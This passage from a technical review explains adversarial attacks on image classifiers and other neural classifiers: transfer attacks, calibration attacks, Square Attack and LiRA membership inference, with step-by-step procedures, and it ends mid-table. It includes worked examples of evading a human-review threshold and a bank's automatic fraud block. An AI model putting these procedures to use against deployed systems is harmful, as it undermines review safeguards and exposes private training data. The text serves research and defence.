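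The vanishing gradient can't fully explain the stall, though both groups blame it. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes full-sized steps even when the gradient is tiny. An earlier loss called Po+Trip makes the gradient grow during the attack, but its lead also levelled off, and it reached only 54.8% on DenseNet-121. Rounding isn't the cause either, because a lead of 10 is too small for it to matter in single precision.

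Another possible explanation is how the loss divides its downward push among the wrong classes. Suppose the attack has moved the logits for dog, cat and fox to 12, 2 and 1. For every unit of upward push on dog, ordinary cross-entropy pushes cat down by 0.73 and fox by 0.27. At T = 5 the figures are 0.55 and 0.45. With a thousand classes, ordinary cross-entropy may concentrate on the few wrong classes with the highest logits, while a high temperature spreads the push across all the wrong classes. The second model may give its highest wrong logits to different classes, so pushing down only the source model's top few is less useful.

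At a very high temperature, each of the 999 other classes receives about a thousandth of the push. Weng and colleagues show that the direction is then almost the same as the logit loss's, provided the classes' last-layer weights average close to zero. Their results support this, since transfer to DenseNet-121 at T = 100 was 72.3%, almost the same as with the logit loss. Transfer had risen from 19.5% at T = 0.5 to 77.8% at T = 5 before falling to that level.

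A larger target logit doesn't always mean better transfer. In plots from the journal version of *Logit Margin Matters*, the target's logit rises to roughly 30 with cross-entropy, 120 at T = 5 and 170 with the logit loss, but T = 5 transferred best of the three from ResNet-50. The logit loss also raised the other classes' logits substantially. Adding the same positive amount to every logit lowers the logit loss but doesn't change the cross-entropy, the prediction or the confidence.

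### How far transfer goes

The choice of target class strongly affects how well attacks using cross-entropy transfer. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 77.4% of them transferred when the target was the class with the second-highest logit, but only 7.0% did when it was the class with the lowest. The same change lowered the transfer rate from 83.7% to 52.4% for the logit loss and from 91.3% to 58.8% for T = 5. A test with easy targets would therefore hide most of the difference between the losses.

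The source network matters even more. Starting from VGG-16, cross-entropy stayed at or below 0.6% on every other network, and the best of the individual losses reached 14.5%. Here T = 5 was worse than the logit loss, with 7.8% versus 13.9% on DenseNet-121. Starting from Inception-v3, none of the individual losses exceeded 3.3%.

Weng and colleagues also attacked Google's commercial image-recognition service with 100 images made using all four networks at once. The service returned the chosen class for 16 images with the logit loss and 15 with T = 5. About half of the images changed its answer in some way. In separate tests with a stronger attack that renders each image onto 3D objects, up to 93.3% of examples transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, but at most 1.7% transferred to either of two adversarially trained networks. A large lead on an ordinary network is evidently not enough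 to make examples transfer reliably to adversarially trained ones.

These rates are for convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2016 and may not hold for current models. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still gives the same explanation, listing the vanishing lead among the obstacles to targeted transfer.

### What a confidence of 1 can hide

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, kept attacking a ResNet-50 long after its prediction had changed. For the first set of images, they repeatedly raised the logit for "radio". For the second, they raised two classes' logits together, always increasing the lower one more.

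| Image | Prediction | Highest logits, approximately | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Arctic fox | 20, 5 | 0.99 |
| One class raised | Radio | 100, 10 | 1 |
| One class raised | Radio | 500, 12 | 1 |
| One class raised | Radio | 4000, 40 | 1 |
| Natural | Apple | 19, 16, 4 | 0.95 |
| Two classes raised | Radio | 39, 38, 7 | 0.75 |
| Two classes raised | Radio | 190, 189, 10 | 0.71 |
| Two classes raised | Radio | 523, 522, 14 | 0.57 |

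The largest logit for any natural image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the largest for the radio class was about 23. The logits of 100, 500 and 4000 are all far above these values, but the confidence is effectively the same for all three.

In the two-class images, the confidence depends almost entirely on the difference between the top two logits. A confidence of 0.57 corresponds to a difference of 0.28 (the logits in the table are rounded). The third-highest logit is more than 500 lower, so the other 998 classes have almost no probability, yet the prediction looks uncertain from its confidence. Raising the logits of ten classes together could lower the confidence to about 0.1.

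To compare confidence with transfer, Ozbulak and colleagues ran both attacks on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, starting from 2,500 images that all three networks classified correctly. For transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, confidence jumped to almost 100% at the start of the one-class attack, while the share of images that transferred kept rising. In the two-class attack, confidence stayed near 0.6 as transfer increased. The curves all end at 100% transfer because, for each pair of networks, the researchers removed the 200 to 500 images that never transferred. The curves therefore indicate how transfer changes during an attack, but not how often it succeeds overall.

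These attacks kept the pixels within the valid range but didn't limit the distance from the original image. Logits can also become very large when the changes are limited. Weng and colleagues' logit loss raised the target's logit well above 100 on a ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255.

### High confidence far from the training data

A model can also be highly confident about an input that resembles nothing it was trained on. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is an exactly linear function of the input.

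Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the difference between the logits of classes k and j is

$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ and $v_j$ are the slopes of the two logits in that region and $a_k$ and $a_j$ are constants. The class whose logit rises fastest along this line takes the lead, and its lead grows without limit, so the confidence approaches 1. Raising the temperature only means that α has to be larger.

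The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the region, but identical slopes would be very unusual in a trained network. It holds for almost every x, meaning that a random input has zero probability of being an exception. It also requires unbounded inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values can't exceed full brightness.

Hein and colleagues therefore tested this in practice by multiplying images of random noise by the smallest α that gave a confidence of 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then lowered every value above full brightness to full brightness to make the inputs valid images again. The CIFAR-10 network still had a confidence above 95% for 99.9% of them. At α = 8.1, about 88% of the values in such an image would be at full brightness, so it would look mostly white.

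Training can reduce the problem within the range of valid images. Adversarial confidence enhanced training adds noise images to the training data. It searches near each one for the change that makes the network most confident, then penalises that confidence. On CIFAR-10, the share of rescaled noise images with a confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and accuracy on ordinary test images improved slightly. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the share fell only to 50.2%. The search is necessary, because a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise without it had an average confidence of 0.100 on plain noise but 0.985 on noise an attacker had adjusted.

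### Can confidence or logit size expose an attack?

If attacked images usually had low confidence, a user could reject uncertain predictions. Hein and colleagues tested whether they do, using projected gradient descent on four datasets. The limits on the perturbation were large, at 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for the others on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the chance that a random clean image has higher confidence than a random attacked one. A value of 50% means that confidence doesn't distinguish the two.

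| Dataset | Average confidence, clean | Average confidence, attacked | Clean higher, ordinary training | Clean higher, training on adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.999 | 35.8% | 69.2% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 3.4% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.999 | 1.0% | 26.7% |

The first two confidence columns are also for networks trained the ordinary way. Rejecting low-confidence predictions on these networks would mostly reject clean images. Training on adjusted noise helped on every dataset, but on CIFAR-10 it only raised the result to chance.

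Given a figure as low as 0.4%, the opposite rule of rejecting predictions that are *too* confident would work well against that particular attack on SVHN. But an attacker can evade this rule by choosing a smaller gap. An average clean CIFAR-10 image has a confidence of 0.949, which corresponds to a gap between 2.9 and 5.1, so an attacker who sets κ in that range gets a wrong answer with about the same confidence as a typical clean image.

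Detectors of AI-generated images also make confident errors. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, altered a horizontal band covering 22% of each synthetic image, by at most 16/255. The detector's expected calibration error rose from 0.167 on clean images to 0.251 with the band at the bottom and 0.237 with it at the top. They report that the detector became overconfident on the synthetic images it mistook for real. A moderator who trusted its confidence would have had little reason to check them.

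Ozbulak and colleagues suggest using the logits as a first defence against attacks. On their ResNet-50, flagging any logit above 52 would catch all the attacked images in the table except the one with logits of 39 and 38. A separate limit for each class would catch that one too, because no natural image had a radio logit above 23. The check takes almost no computation and uses information that softmax discards.

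Their experiments don't include an attacker who knows about the check. Such an attacker could set κ to a moderate lead and add a penalty whenever the target's logit exceeds, say, 20. The photograph of the arctic fox had logits of about 20 and 5 and a confidence of 0.99, so a prediction can be highly confident while its logits stay within the natural range. A wrong prediction doesn't need an unusually large logit either, though the penalty may require a different change to the image and may make some images harder to attack.

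A limit on logit size may miss transfer attacks. Attackers who rely on transfer want a large lead on their source model. A lead of 20, for example, would be unusually large for the ordinary MNIST network that Carlini and Wagner measured. But the defender sees only the logits of their own model, which may look normal even when the source's are enormous. An attacker with full access to the defended model doesn't need transfer and can use a small lead. The limit is therefore best at catching attackers who push the gap much further than they need to.

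## Attacks that change the confidence and keep the predicted class

An attacker can shrink the logit gap almost to zero, or widen it as far as the network allows, without changing the prediction. If the attacker raises the cat photograph's dog logit from 2 to 4.9, the confidence falls from 0.936 to 0.520, but the prediction is still cat. An accuracy test counts only right and wrong predictions, so the attack doesn't change its result.

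### Moving right and wrong predictions in opposite directions

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced the attack on confidence estimation (ACE). It moves correctly classified images towards the boundary and misclassified images away from it:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to the pixels, and keep only the signs.
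2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers this probability. If it is wrong, move every value in the direction that raises it.
3. If the predicted class has changed, return to the original image and try again with a smaller ε.
4. After a set number of failures, leave the image as it was.

An attacker who can't inspect the model can take the gradient from a group of other models and query the target only for its label. In one example, the image classifier EfficientNet labels a tank correctly with high confidence and, with low confidence, mistakes binoculars for a tank. After the attack, it is more confident about the binoculars.

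The changes can be smaller than those in an ordinary attack because no image has to reach the decision boundary. The attack can also partly succeed, since the confidence ranking gets a little worse each time a wrong prediction gets higher confidence than a correct one.

The ranking of predictions by confidence matters to anyone who acts only on those above a threshold. The coverage is the share of inputs above the threshold, and the selective risk is the error rate among them. Without an attack, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of about 5% on all images but 0.5% on the most confident 80%. Under the strongest attack Galil and El-Yaniv tried on EfficientNet, about 20% of its most confident ImageNet predictions were wrong. The network misclassifies roughly 22% of all ImageNet test images, so selecting by confidence was hardly better than selecting at random.

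ACE requires the attacker to know the true class of each image. This makes it hard to use on a large stream of other people's data, but attackers usually know the true class of images they submit themselves.

### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, define four attacks of this kind. Two have their own objectives. If the model predicts class k for the original image, the attacker minimises one of these:

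$$L_{\text{under}} = p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j \qquad\qquad L_{\text{over}} = 1 - p_k$$

In both cases, the predicted class must remain k and no pixel value may change by more than ε. For a correctly classified image, the underconfidence objective is the negative of the probability margin, and the attacker stops just before the margin reaches zero.

The maximum miscalibration attack applies the underconfidence objective to correct predictions and the overconfidence objective to wrong ones, much as ACE does. In the random confidence attack, the attacker draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each image and moves the confidence towards it. The resulting confidences look plausible, but they barely indicate whether a prediction is correct. Only the maximum miscalibration attack requires the true classes.

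In the black-box versions, the attacker uses Square Attack and keeps a random change only if it lowers the objective and leaves the predicted class unchanged. The white-box versions use projected gradient descent, which tends to overshoot the decision boundary. Obadinma and colleagues therefore discard part of each update at random, with a dropout rate of 0.95 for underconfidence attacks and 0.2 for overconfidence attacks.

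### The highest possible calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages confidence and correctness within each bin before comparing them, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The ECE is therefore at most the average distance between each prediction's confidence and its correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong).

A correct prediction contributes at most 1 − 1/K to this average, because the largest of K probabilities can't be below 1/K. A wrong prediction contributes at most 1. If the model's accuracy is q, then

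$$\text{ECE} \le q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

The ECE equals this bound when every correct prediction has a confidence of 1/K, every wrong one has a confidence of 1, and the two groups fall in different bins. One network that Obadinma and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 0.881 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Its correct predictions could contribute up to 0.881 × 0.99 = 0.872 to the ECE and its wrong ones up to 0.119, for a total of 0.991. With two classes, the same accuracy would give a bound of 0.560.

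Pushing every prediction in the same direction does less damage. If all the confidences were 1, the ECE would be 1 − q, or 0.119 for this network. If they were all 1/K, it would be q − 1/K, or 0.871. An attacker can therefore damage an accurate model's calibration far more by lowering its confidence than by raising it.

### Measured effects on calibration

Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects), and a 43-class set of German traffic signs. They used 500 test images from each dataset, an L-infinity limit of 0.05 (about 13/255) and at most 1,000 iterations. The table gives the ECE for the black-box attacks and the median number of queries for the maximum miscalibration attack.

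| Model and dataset | Accuracy | No attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random confidence | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 | 42 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 | 287 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 | 102 |
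| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 | 63 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 | 270 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 | 88 |

The overconfidence attack lowered the ECE in four of the six cases. Before the attack, the ViT on CIFAR-100 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.882 and an accuracy of 0.935. Raising its confidence brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy, even though the attack also aimed to make the wrong predictions more confident. An operator who monitors calibration as well as accuracy could therefore see calibration improve during an attack.

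The strongest attack stayed well short of the theoretical limit. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, an ECE of 0.606 means that the correct predictions had an average confidence of at most about 0.45, compared with a minimum of 0.01.

Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that started near 0.9 on the ResNet, a median of 6 queries lowered the average confidence to 0.78, while raising it to 0.99 took 31. This may be because lowering confidence required a smaller change in the logit gap. By the log-odds formula for two classes, the gap shrinks by 0.9 when confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.78 and widens by 2.4 when it rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

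White-box attacks can do similar damage with much smaller changes. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a limit of 2/255. When they lowered the true class's probability without changing the prediction, the calibration error rose from 3.70% to 47.23%. When they raised the confidence of every prediction, it rose to 23.72%, and a limit of 3/255 gave almost the same figure, 23.73%. This is what one would expect if nearly all the confidences had reached 1, since the calibration error would then equal the network's error rate. (They used bins with equal numbers of predictions, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.)

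Detectors built for ordinary attacks often miss attacks that change the confidence but keep the predicted class. Obadinma and colleagues tested SpectralDefense, which examines an image's frequency spectrum, on the CIFAR-100 ResNet. It scored 100% at separating ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones, where 50% is chance, but only 70.5% for underconfidence attacks and 52.3% for overconfidence attacks. On traffic signs attacked with the white-box versions, it scored between 94.8% and 99.0%.

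### Why a closed gap is not the lowest confidence

The underconfidence objective reaches its minimum when the top two classes tie, whatever the other classes' probabilities are. If dog's logit rises to 5, tying with cat's, and fox's stays at 1, the cat photograph's confidence is 0.495. The lowest possible confidence with three classes is 1/3, which requires all three logits to be equal.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, identified this weakness while attacking graph neural networks. These models classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations or bank accounts linked by payments. The attacker adds or removes links to the target node. Dang and colleagues replaced the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution:

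$$L_{\text{uniform}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log(K p_i)$$

The divergence is zero only when every class has a probability of 1/K. At the tie between cat and dog, the gap objective is zero but the divergence is 0.36, and the gradient of the divergence still pushes fox's logit up and the cat and dog logits down.

On Cora, a citation network, changing only the attack's objective raised the ECE under attack for all nine calibration methods tested. With temperature scaling, for example, the ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.073. The complete attack, which also tries several sequences of changes and avoids links likely to change the predicted class, raised it to 0.089.

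Avoiding those links matters because a single one can change the logits a lot. In a test on 100 nodes, the earlier method succeeded on 76 and lowered confidence by 0.285 on average. The new attack succeeded on all 100 and lowered it by 0.364. But changing links at random also preserved the class every time and lowered confidence by 0.237, about two-thirds as much as the new attack.

Dang and colleagues also claim that overconfidence attacks damage calibration more when the model is more accurate. This doesn't hold for the usual ECE. When every confidence is 1, the ECE is 1 − q, where q is the model's accuracy, so it falls as accuracy rises. Their formula is for a class-by-class version of the ECE, and in the proof they appear to count correct predictions of other classes as errors.

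### What happens to a system with a threshold

Suppose a company uses the cat, dog and fox classifier and sends every prediction with a confidence below 0.8 to a person. An attacker can defeat this rule in either direction:

| Photograph | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Prediction | Confidence | Sent to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, original | 5, 2, 1 | Cat | 0.936 | No |
| Cat, attacked | 5, 3.7, 1 | Cat | 0.775 | Yes |
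| Fox, original | 0, 3, 2 | Dog | 0.705 | Yes |
| Fox, attacked | 0, 5, 2 | Dog | 0.946 | No |

The person now checks a cat that the classifier had already recognised, and nobody checks the fox.

On a larger scale, imagine 1,000 photographs a day. The system accepts 850 predictions, of which 17 are wrong, and refers 150, of which 45 are wrong. An attacker lowers the confidence of 400 correct predictions that the system would have accepted, and raises the confidence of the 45 wrong ones that it would have referred:

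| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Predictions sent to a person | 150 | 505 |
| Errors among those | 45 | 0 |
| Predictions accepted automatically | 850 | 495 |
| Errors among those | 17 (2.0%) | 62 (12.5%) |

The reviewers have more than three times as much work and no errors to find. The company could notice the jump in referrals without knowing any true classes, but an attacker who changed the confidence of only the 45 wrong predictions would slightly reduce the number of referrals.

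An attacker can cross such a threshold with very few queries. For CIFAR-100 images that the ResNet classified with confidence near 0.8, Obadinma and colleagues needed a median of 7 queries to raise the average confidence to 0.91 and 4 to lower it to 0.68. They measured only confidence and calibration, so these results don't show how the attacks would affect a real review team.

Dang and colleagues describe the same problem in fraud detection. A fraudster makes payments to both honest and fraudulent accounts, which lowers a fraud score from 99% to 60%. The model still labels the account fraudulent, but the bank may no longer block it automatically. Emde and colleagues add that an attacker may want the operator to notice the poor calibration, because the operator might then withdraw the model.

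A multi-exit network has additional classifiers attached to its intermediate layers, and it saves computation by stopping at the first one whose confidence reaches a threshold. *A Panda?* (2020) describes an attack that pushes these classifiers towards giving every class the same probability. The image then misses the early exits and passes through more of the network, so the operator loses the saving even if the final prediction is correct. A tie between two classes might not be enough, because it can leave a confidence of almost 0.5, which would satisfy a threshold below that.

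*Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) manipulates the choice of exit to leak private information about the input. The main experiments use a confidence threshold of 0.9. When the threshold was varied, the attack's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed above 0.65, while earlier methods scored below 0.35.

A model's confidence also affects the people who see it. Obadinma and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which users relied more on a model when it showed high confidence. In a 2023 study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, a few confident errors were enough to damage users' trust, which was slow to recover. Correct answers with low confidence also reduced trust, but by less. No attacker appears in the summaries of these studies, so the studies are only indirect evidence of how a calibration attack would affect a team of reviewers.

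### Recalibration and adversarial training

Obadinma and colleagues tested existing defences and two of their own against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives the ECE on CIFAR-100 before and after the black-box attack.

| Defence | ResNet, before | ResNet, after | ViT, before | ViT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.064 | 0.616 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.014 | 0.568 |
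| Spline recalibration | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.405 |
| Adversarial training | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.066 | 0.519 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.026 | 0.537 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but gave almost no protection against these attacks. It divides the logits by a fixed number, so a gap that the attacker has reduced to zero stays at zero.

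Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, helped more but reduced the ResNet's accuracy from about 0.88 to 0.79. Training on calibration attacks instead reduced accuracy less but gave less protection. Results also varied by dataset. On Caltech-101, the adversarially trained ResNet had an ECE of 0.079 after the attack, compared with 0.347 for temperature scaling.

Three of the most robust public models for CIFAR-100 had ECEs of 0.137 to 0.190 before the attack and 0.209 to 0.248 after it. Emde and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where the most damaging attack at 2/255 raised the calibration error of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 9.03% to 13.54%. Raising the confidence of all its predictions reduced the error to 0.91%, so the network must have been underconfident before the attack.

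Compression scaling has the lowest ECE after the attack in both columns, but this is partly an artefact of the measure. The method is based on the assumption that an accurate model should be confident, and it maps all confidences into the top three or four of 15 equal bins. With three bins, the lowest possible confidence is 0.8, so the company in the example would never refer a prediction. Obadinma and colleagues suggest referring a fixed percentage of the least confident predictions instead. That would work only if the wrong predictions still ranked near the bottom, and the attack is designed to raise their confidence.

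### Certifying calibration

A certificate is a mathematical limit on what any attack of a given size can do. Emde and colleagues start with a classifier with two guarantees for each input: the predicted class can't change within a given L2 distance, and the confidence must stay between known limits. They obtain both guarantees by averaging the model's output over many noisy copies of the input.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness. In the worst case, every correct prediction has confidence at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit. With limits of 0.70 and 0.95, a correct prediction contributes 0.09 and a wrong one about 0.90.

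The worst ECE is harder to find because these extreme values may put correct and wrong predictions in the same bin, where their errors partly cancel. Emde and colleagues therefore search over both the confidences and the assignment of predictions to bins. Their solution is approximate, so the true worst ECE may be higher than they report.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a certificate for existing medical image classifiers that needs no retraining. For each confidence bin, they bound the calibration error under any change of L2 length up to R:

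$$\text{error under attack} \le \text{clean error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}} + L R$$

The middle term accounts for sampling error with m images, with a 5% risk of failure when α = 0.05. L is the steepest slope of the confidence for any image in the bin. With a clean error of 0.04, m = 100, L = 0.4 and R = 0.1, the limit is 0.04 + 0.136 + 0.04 = 0.216.

The guarantee assumes that the images used to compute the limit come from the same distribution as the images the classifier receives in use. It also covers only images whose confidence can't leave the bin. In the example, an attack can move the confidence by up to 0.04, so if the bin runs from 0.8 to 0.9, the guarantee covers only images with confidence between 0.84 and 0.86. It doesn't cover the images that an attacker could push across a threshold at 0.8.

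A more serious weakness is that Fillioux and colleagues measure the slope only at the original image. The confidence may change more steeply a short distance away, which would make the last term too small. The result therefore estimates the worst case but does not strictly prove it.

They tested the limits on 11 medical image tasks with R = 0.1. On the eight tasks whose test images resembled the calibration images, a small Vision Transformer's limits held for 98% to 99% of bins under random noise, but for only 90% under projected gradient descent, below the 95% expected if the assumptions held. The limits were also loose, on average about 0.4 from the measured errors. Under a shift in the data, a ResNet-18's limits held for only 23% of bins against projected gradient descent.

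The certified changes are also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel value by 0.1 reaches the L2 limit. Obadinma and colleagues let every value change by up to 0.05, which allows an L2 distance of up to 19.4 on a 224 by 224 colour image.

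## What attackers learn from returned scores

Many services run a classifier on their own servers and return its probabilities with each prediction. Anyone who can submit an image can recover every difference between logits, because $\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j$. If the service returns 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for fox, an attacker can calculate the logit gap as $\log(0.936/0.047) \approx 2.99$. The true gap is 3, and the small error comes from rounding the probabilities.

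Suppose the attacker alters the photograph slightly and the service now returns 0.932, 0.051 and 0.017. The prediction is still cat, but the gap has fallen from 2.99 to 2.91, so the attacker keeps the change and tries another. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) similarly defines a score-based query attack as an attempt to push the true-class gap below zero within a fixed number of queries. Attackers can also use the scores to find out whether an image was in the training data, or to build a copy of the model.

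### Searching with scores

A white-box attacker gets all the slopes of the gap from one pass of backpropagation. A black-box attacker can measure them one at a time, by raising a pixel value by a small amount h, lowering it by h, and comparing the two gaps:

$$s_i \approx \frac{g(x + h e_i) - g(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a change of 1 in pixel value i alone. This finite difference takes two queries per value, so one gradient requires 6,144 queries for a 32 by 32 colour image and about 300,000 for an ImageNet photograph. Projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step. Later methods used fewer queries by changing many values at once along random directions, or by treating blocks of pixels as single values.

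Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient altogether. Their attack under an L-infinity limit works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the whole square to either ε above or ε below the original values.
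3. Query the model. Keep the square if the true-class gap fell, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the prediction changes or the queries run out.

On a 224 by 224 image with 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from 50 pixels a side to 3. The shape matters because convolutional networks first apply small square filters across the image, and a square patch contains more complete filter positions than any other shape with the same number of pixels. On a ResNet-50, the attack took an average of 401 queries when it changed scattered pixels independently and 73 when it changed squares uniformly.

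The table compares it with Bandits, which estimates gradients, and SignHunter, which estimates only their signs. Each attack ran on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 (about 13/255) and up to 10,000 queries per image. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Attack | Failures, ResNet-50 | Mean queries | Median queries | Failures, Inception-v3 | Mean queries | Median queries |
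|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 1.4% | 727 | 136 | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

On a third network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the initial stripes were enough for at least half of the images. The attack was harder under an L2 limit of 5. It failed on 0.7% of images for ResNet-50 and took 616 queries on average, while for Inception-v3 it failed on 7.1% and took 1,100. None of these networks had any defence.

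Gradient masking doesn't stop Square Attack, which uses no gradients. On an MNIST model trained with clean logit pairing, one run of projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 62.4%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 6.1%. Projected gradient descent needed 10,000 restarts to reach 4.1%.

### Searching with labels only

If the service returns only the word "cat", the attacker can't tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 0.1, and small changes to the original photograph reveal nothing. The attacker has to start with an image that the classifier already labels differently, such as a photograph of a dog, and search for the boundary along the straight line between the two images. Each query halves the part of the line where the boundary could be, so ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

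At the boundary the gap is zero, and even a tiny change can flip the label. The attacker tries many small random changes there and notes which ones give "dog". The average of those changes minus the average of the changes that give "cat" points roughly in the direction in which the gap falls fastest. The attacker uses this direction to find a boundary point closer to the original photograph, then repeats the process.

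A label such as "cat" or "dog" shows only which side of the boundary an image is on, whereas a score also shows how much the logit gap changed. Hiding the scores therefore slows the search for an adversarial example, but it doesn't move the boundary. The attacker may also avoid most queries by making adversarial examples on a substitute model and transferring them to the target.

### Membership inference

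A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular example. The answer can be private. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where taking part can reveal that someone has the disease. Training tends to widen the true-class gap on the examples it uses, so an unusually wide gap is a clue that the model was trained on that example.

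The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), introduced by Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, measures this with the log-odds of the true class. If that class has probability p, the softmax denominators of p and 1 − p cancel, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_y - \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}$$

The last term is the log-sum-exp of the other logits. It is at least as large as the highest of them, and larger by at most log(K − 1), so the log-odds are a smoothed version of the true-class gap. For the cat photograph, the log-odds are 5 − 2.31 = 2.69 and the gap is 3. Carlini and colleagues found that the gap worked about as well as the log-odds, and they recommend it to anyone who can see the logits.

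To test one example, the attacker proceeds in three steps:

1. Train many imitations of the target, called shadow models, half of them with the example and half without it.
2. Record the log-odds that each shadow model gives the example's true class, and fit one normal curve to each half.
3. Query the target model and divide the height of the "with" curve at its answer by the height of the "without" curve.

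Suppose the log-odds for one image average 6 when the image is in the training data and 3 when it isn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model's log-odds are 5.5, that value is about 20 times as likely if the image was in the training data, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easier image, the averages might be 9 and 8.8. A value of 8.9 is then equally likely either way, although it is much higher than 5.5. An attack that used one threshold for all images would wrongly treat the second image as the more likely member.

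The log-odds scale also helps because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, where a normal curve fits them badly. One version of the attack needs less computation because the attacker trains shadow models only on data that excludes the example. In a simple form of that version, switching from the loss to the log-odds raised the share of CIFAR-10 members identified from 1.3% to 4.7%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

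Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks should be judged at low false-positive rates because an attack with above-chance average accuracy can still be useless. An older method flagged every image with a low loss and was right about 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the full LiRA found 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members and 27.6% of CIFAR-100 members. At 0.001%, it found 2.2% and 11.2%, respectively.

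An accusation is less reliable when members are rarer among the candidates. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the CIFAR-10 attack makes 2,100 correct accusations and 25 false ones if there are 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. If only 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, the same attack makes 84 correct accusations and 99 false ones.

Jebreel and Sánchez retested LiRA under less favourable assumptions. They added stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied image alterations during training, and in a further test fine-tuned a different network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The "members found" columns are for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and differ in whether LiRA estimates the spread of the curves separately for each image or uses a shared value. Precision is the share of accusations that are correct when 1% of candidates are members.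 It was calculated for the shared-spread version, using a stricter threshold set to target 0.001% false positives.

| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members found, separate spreads | Members found, shared spread | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.63% | 71.0 | 10.27% | 9.14% | 93.10% |
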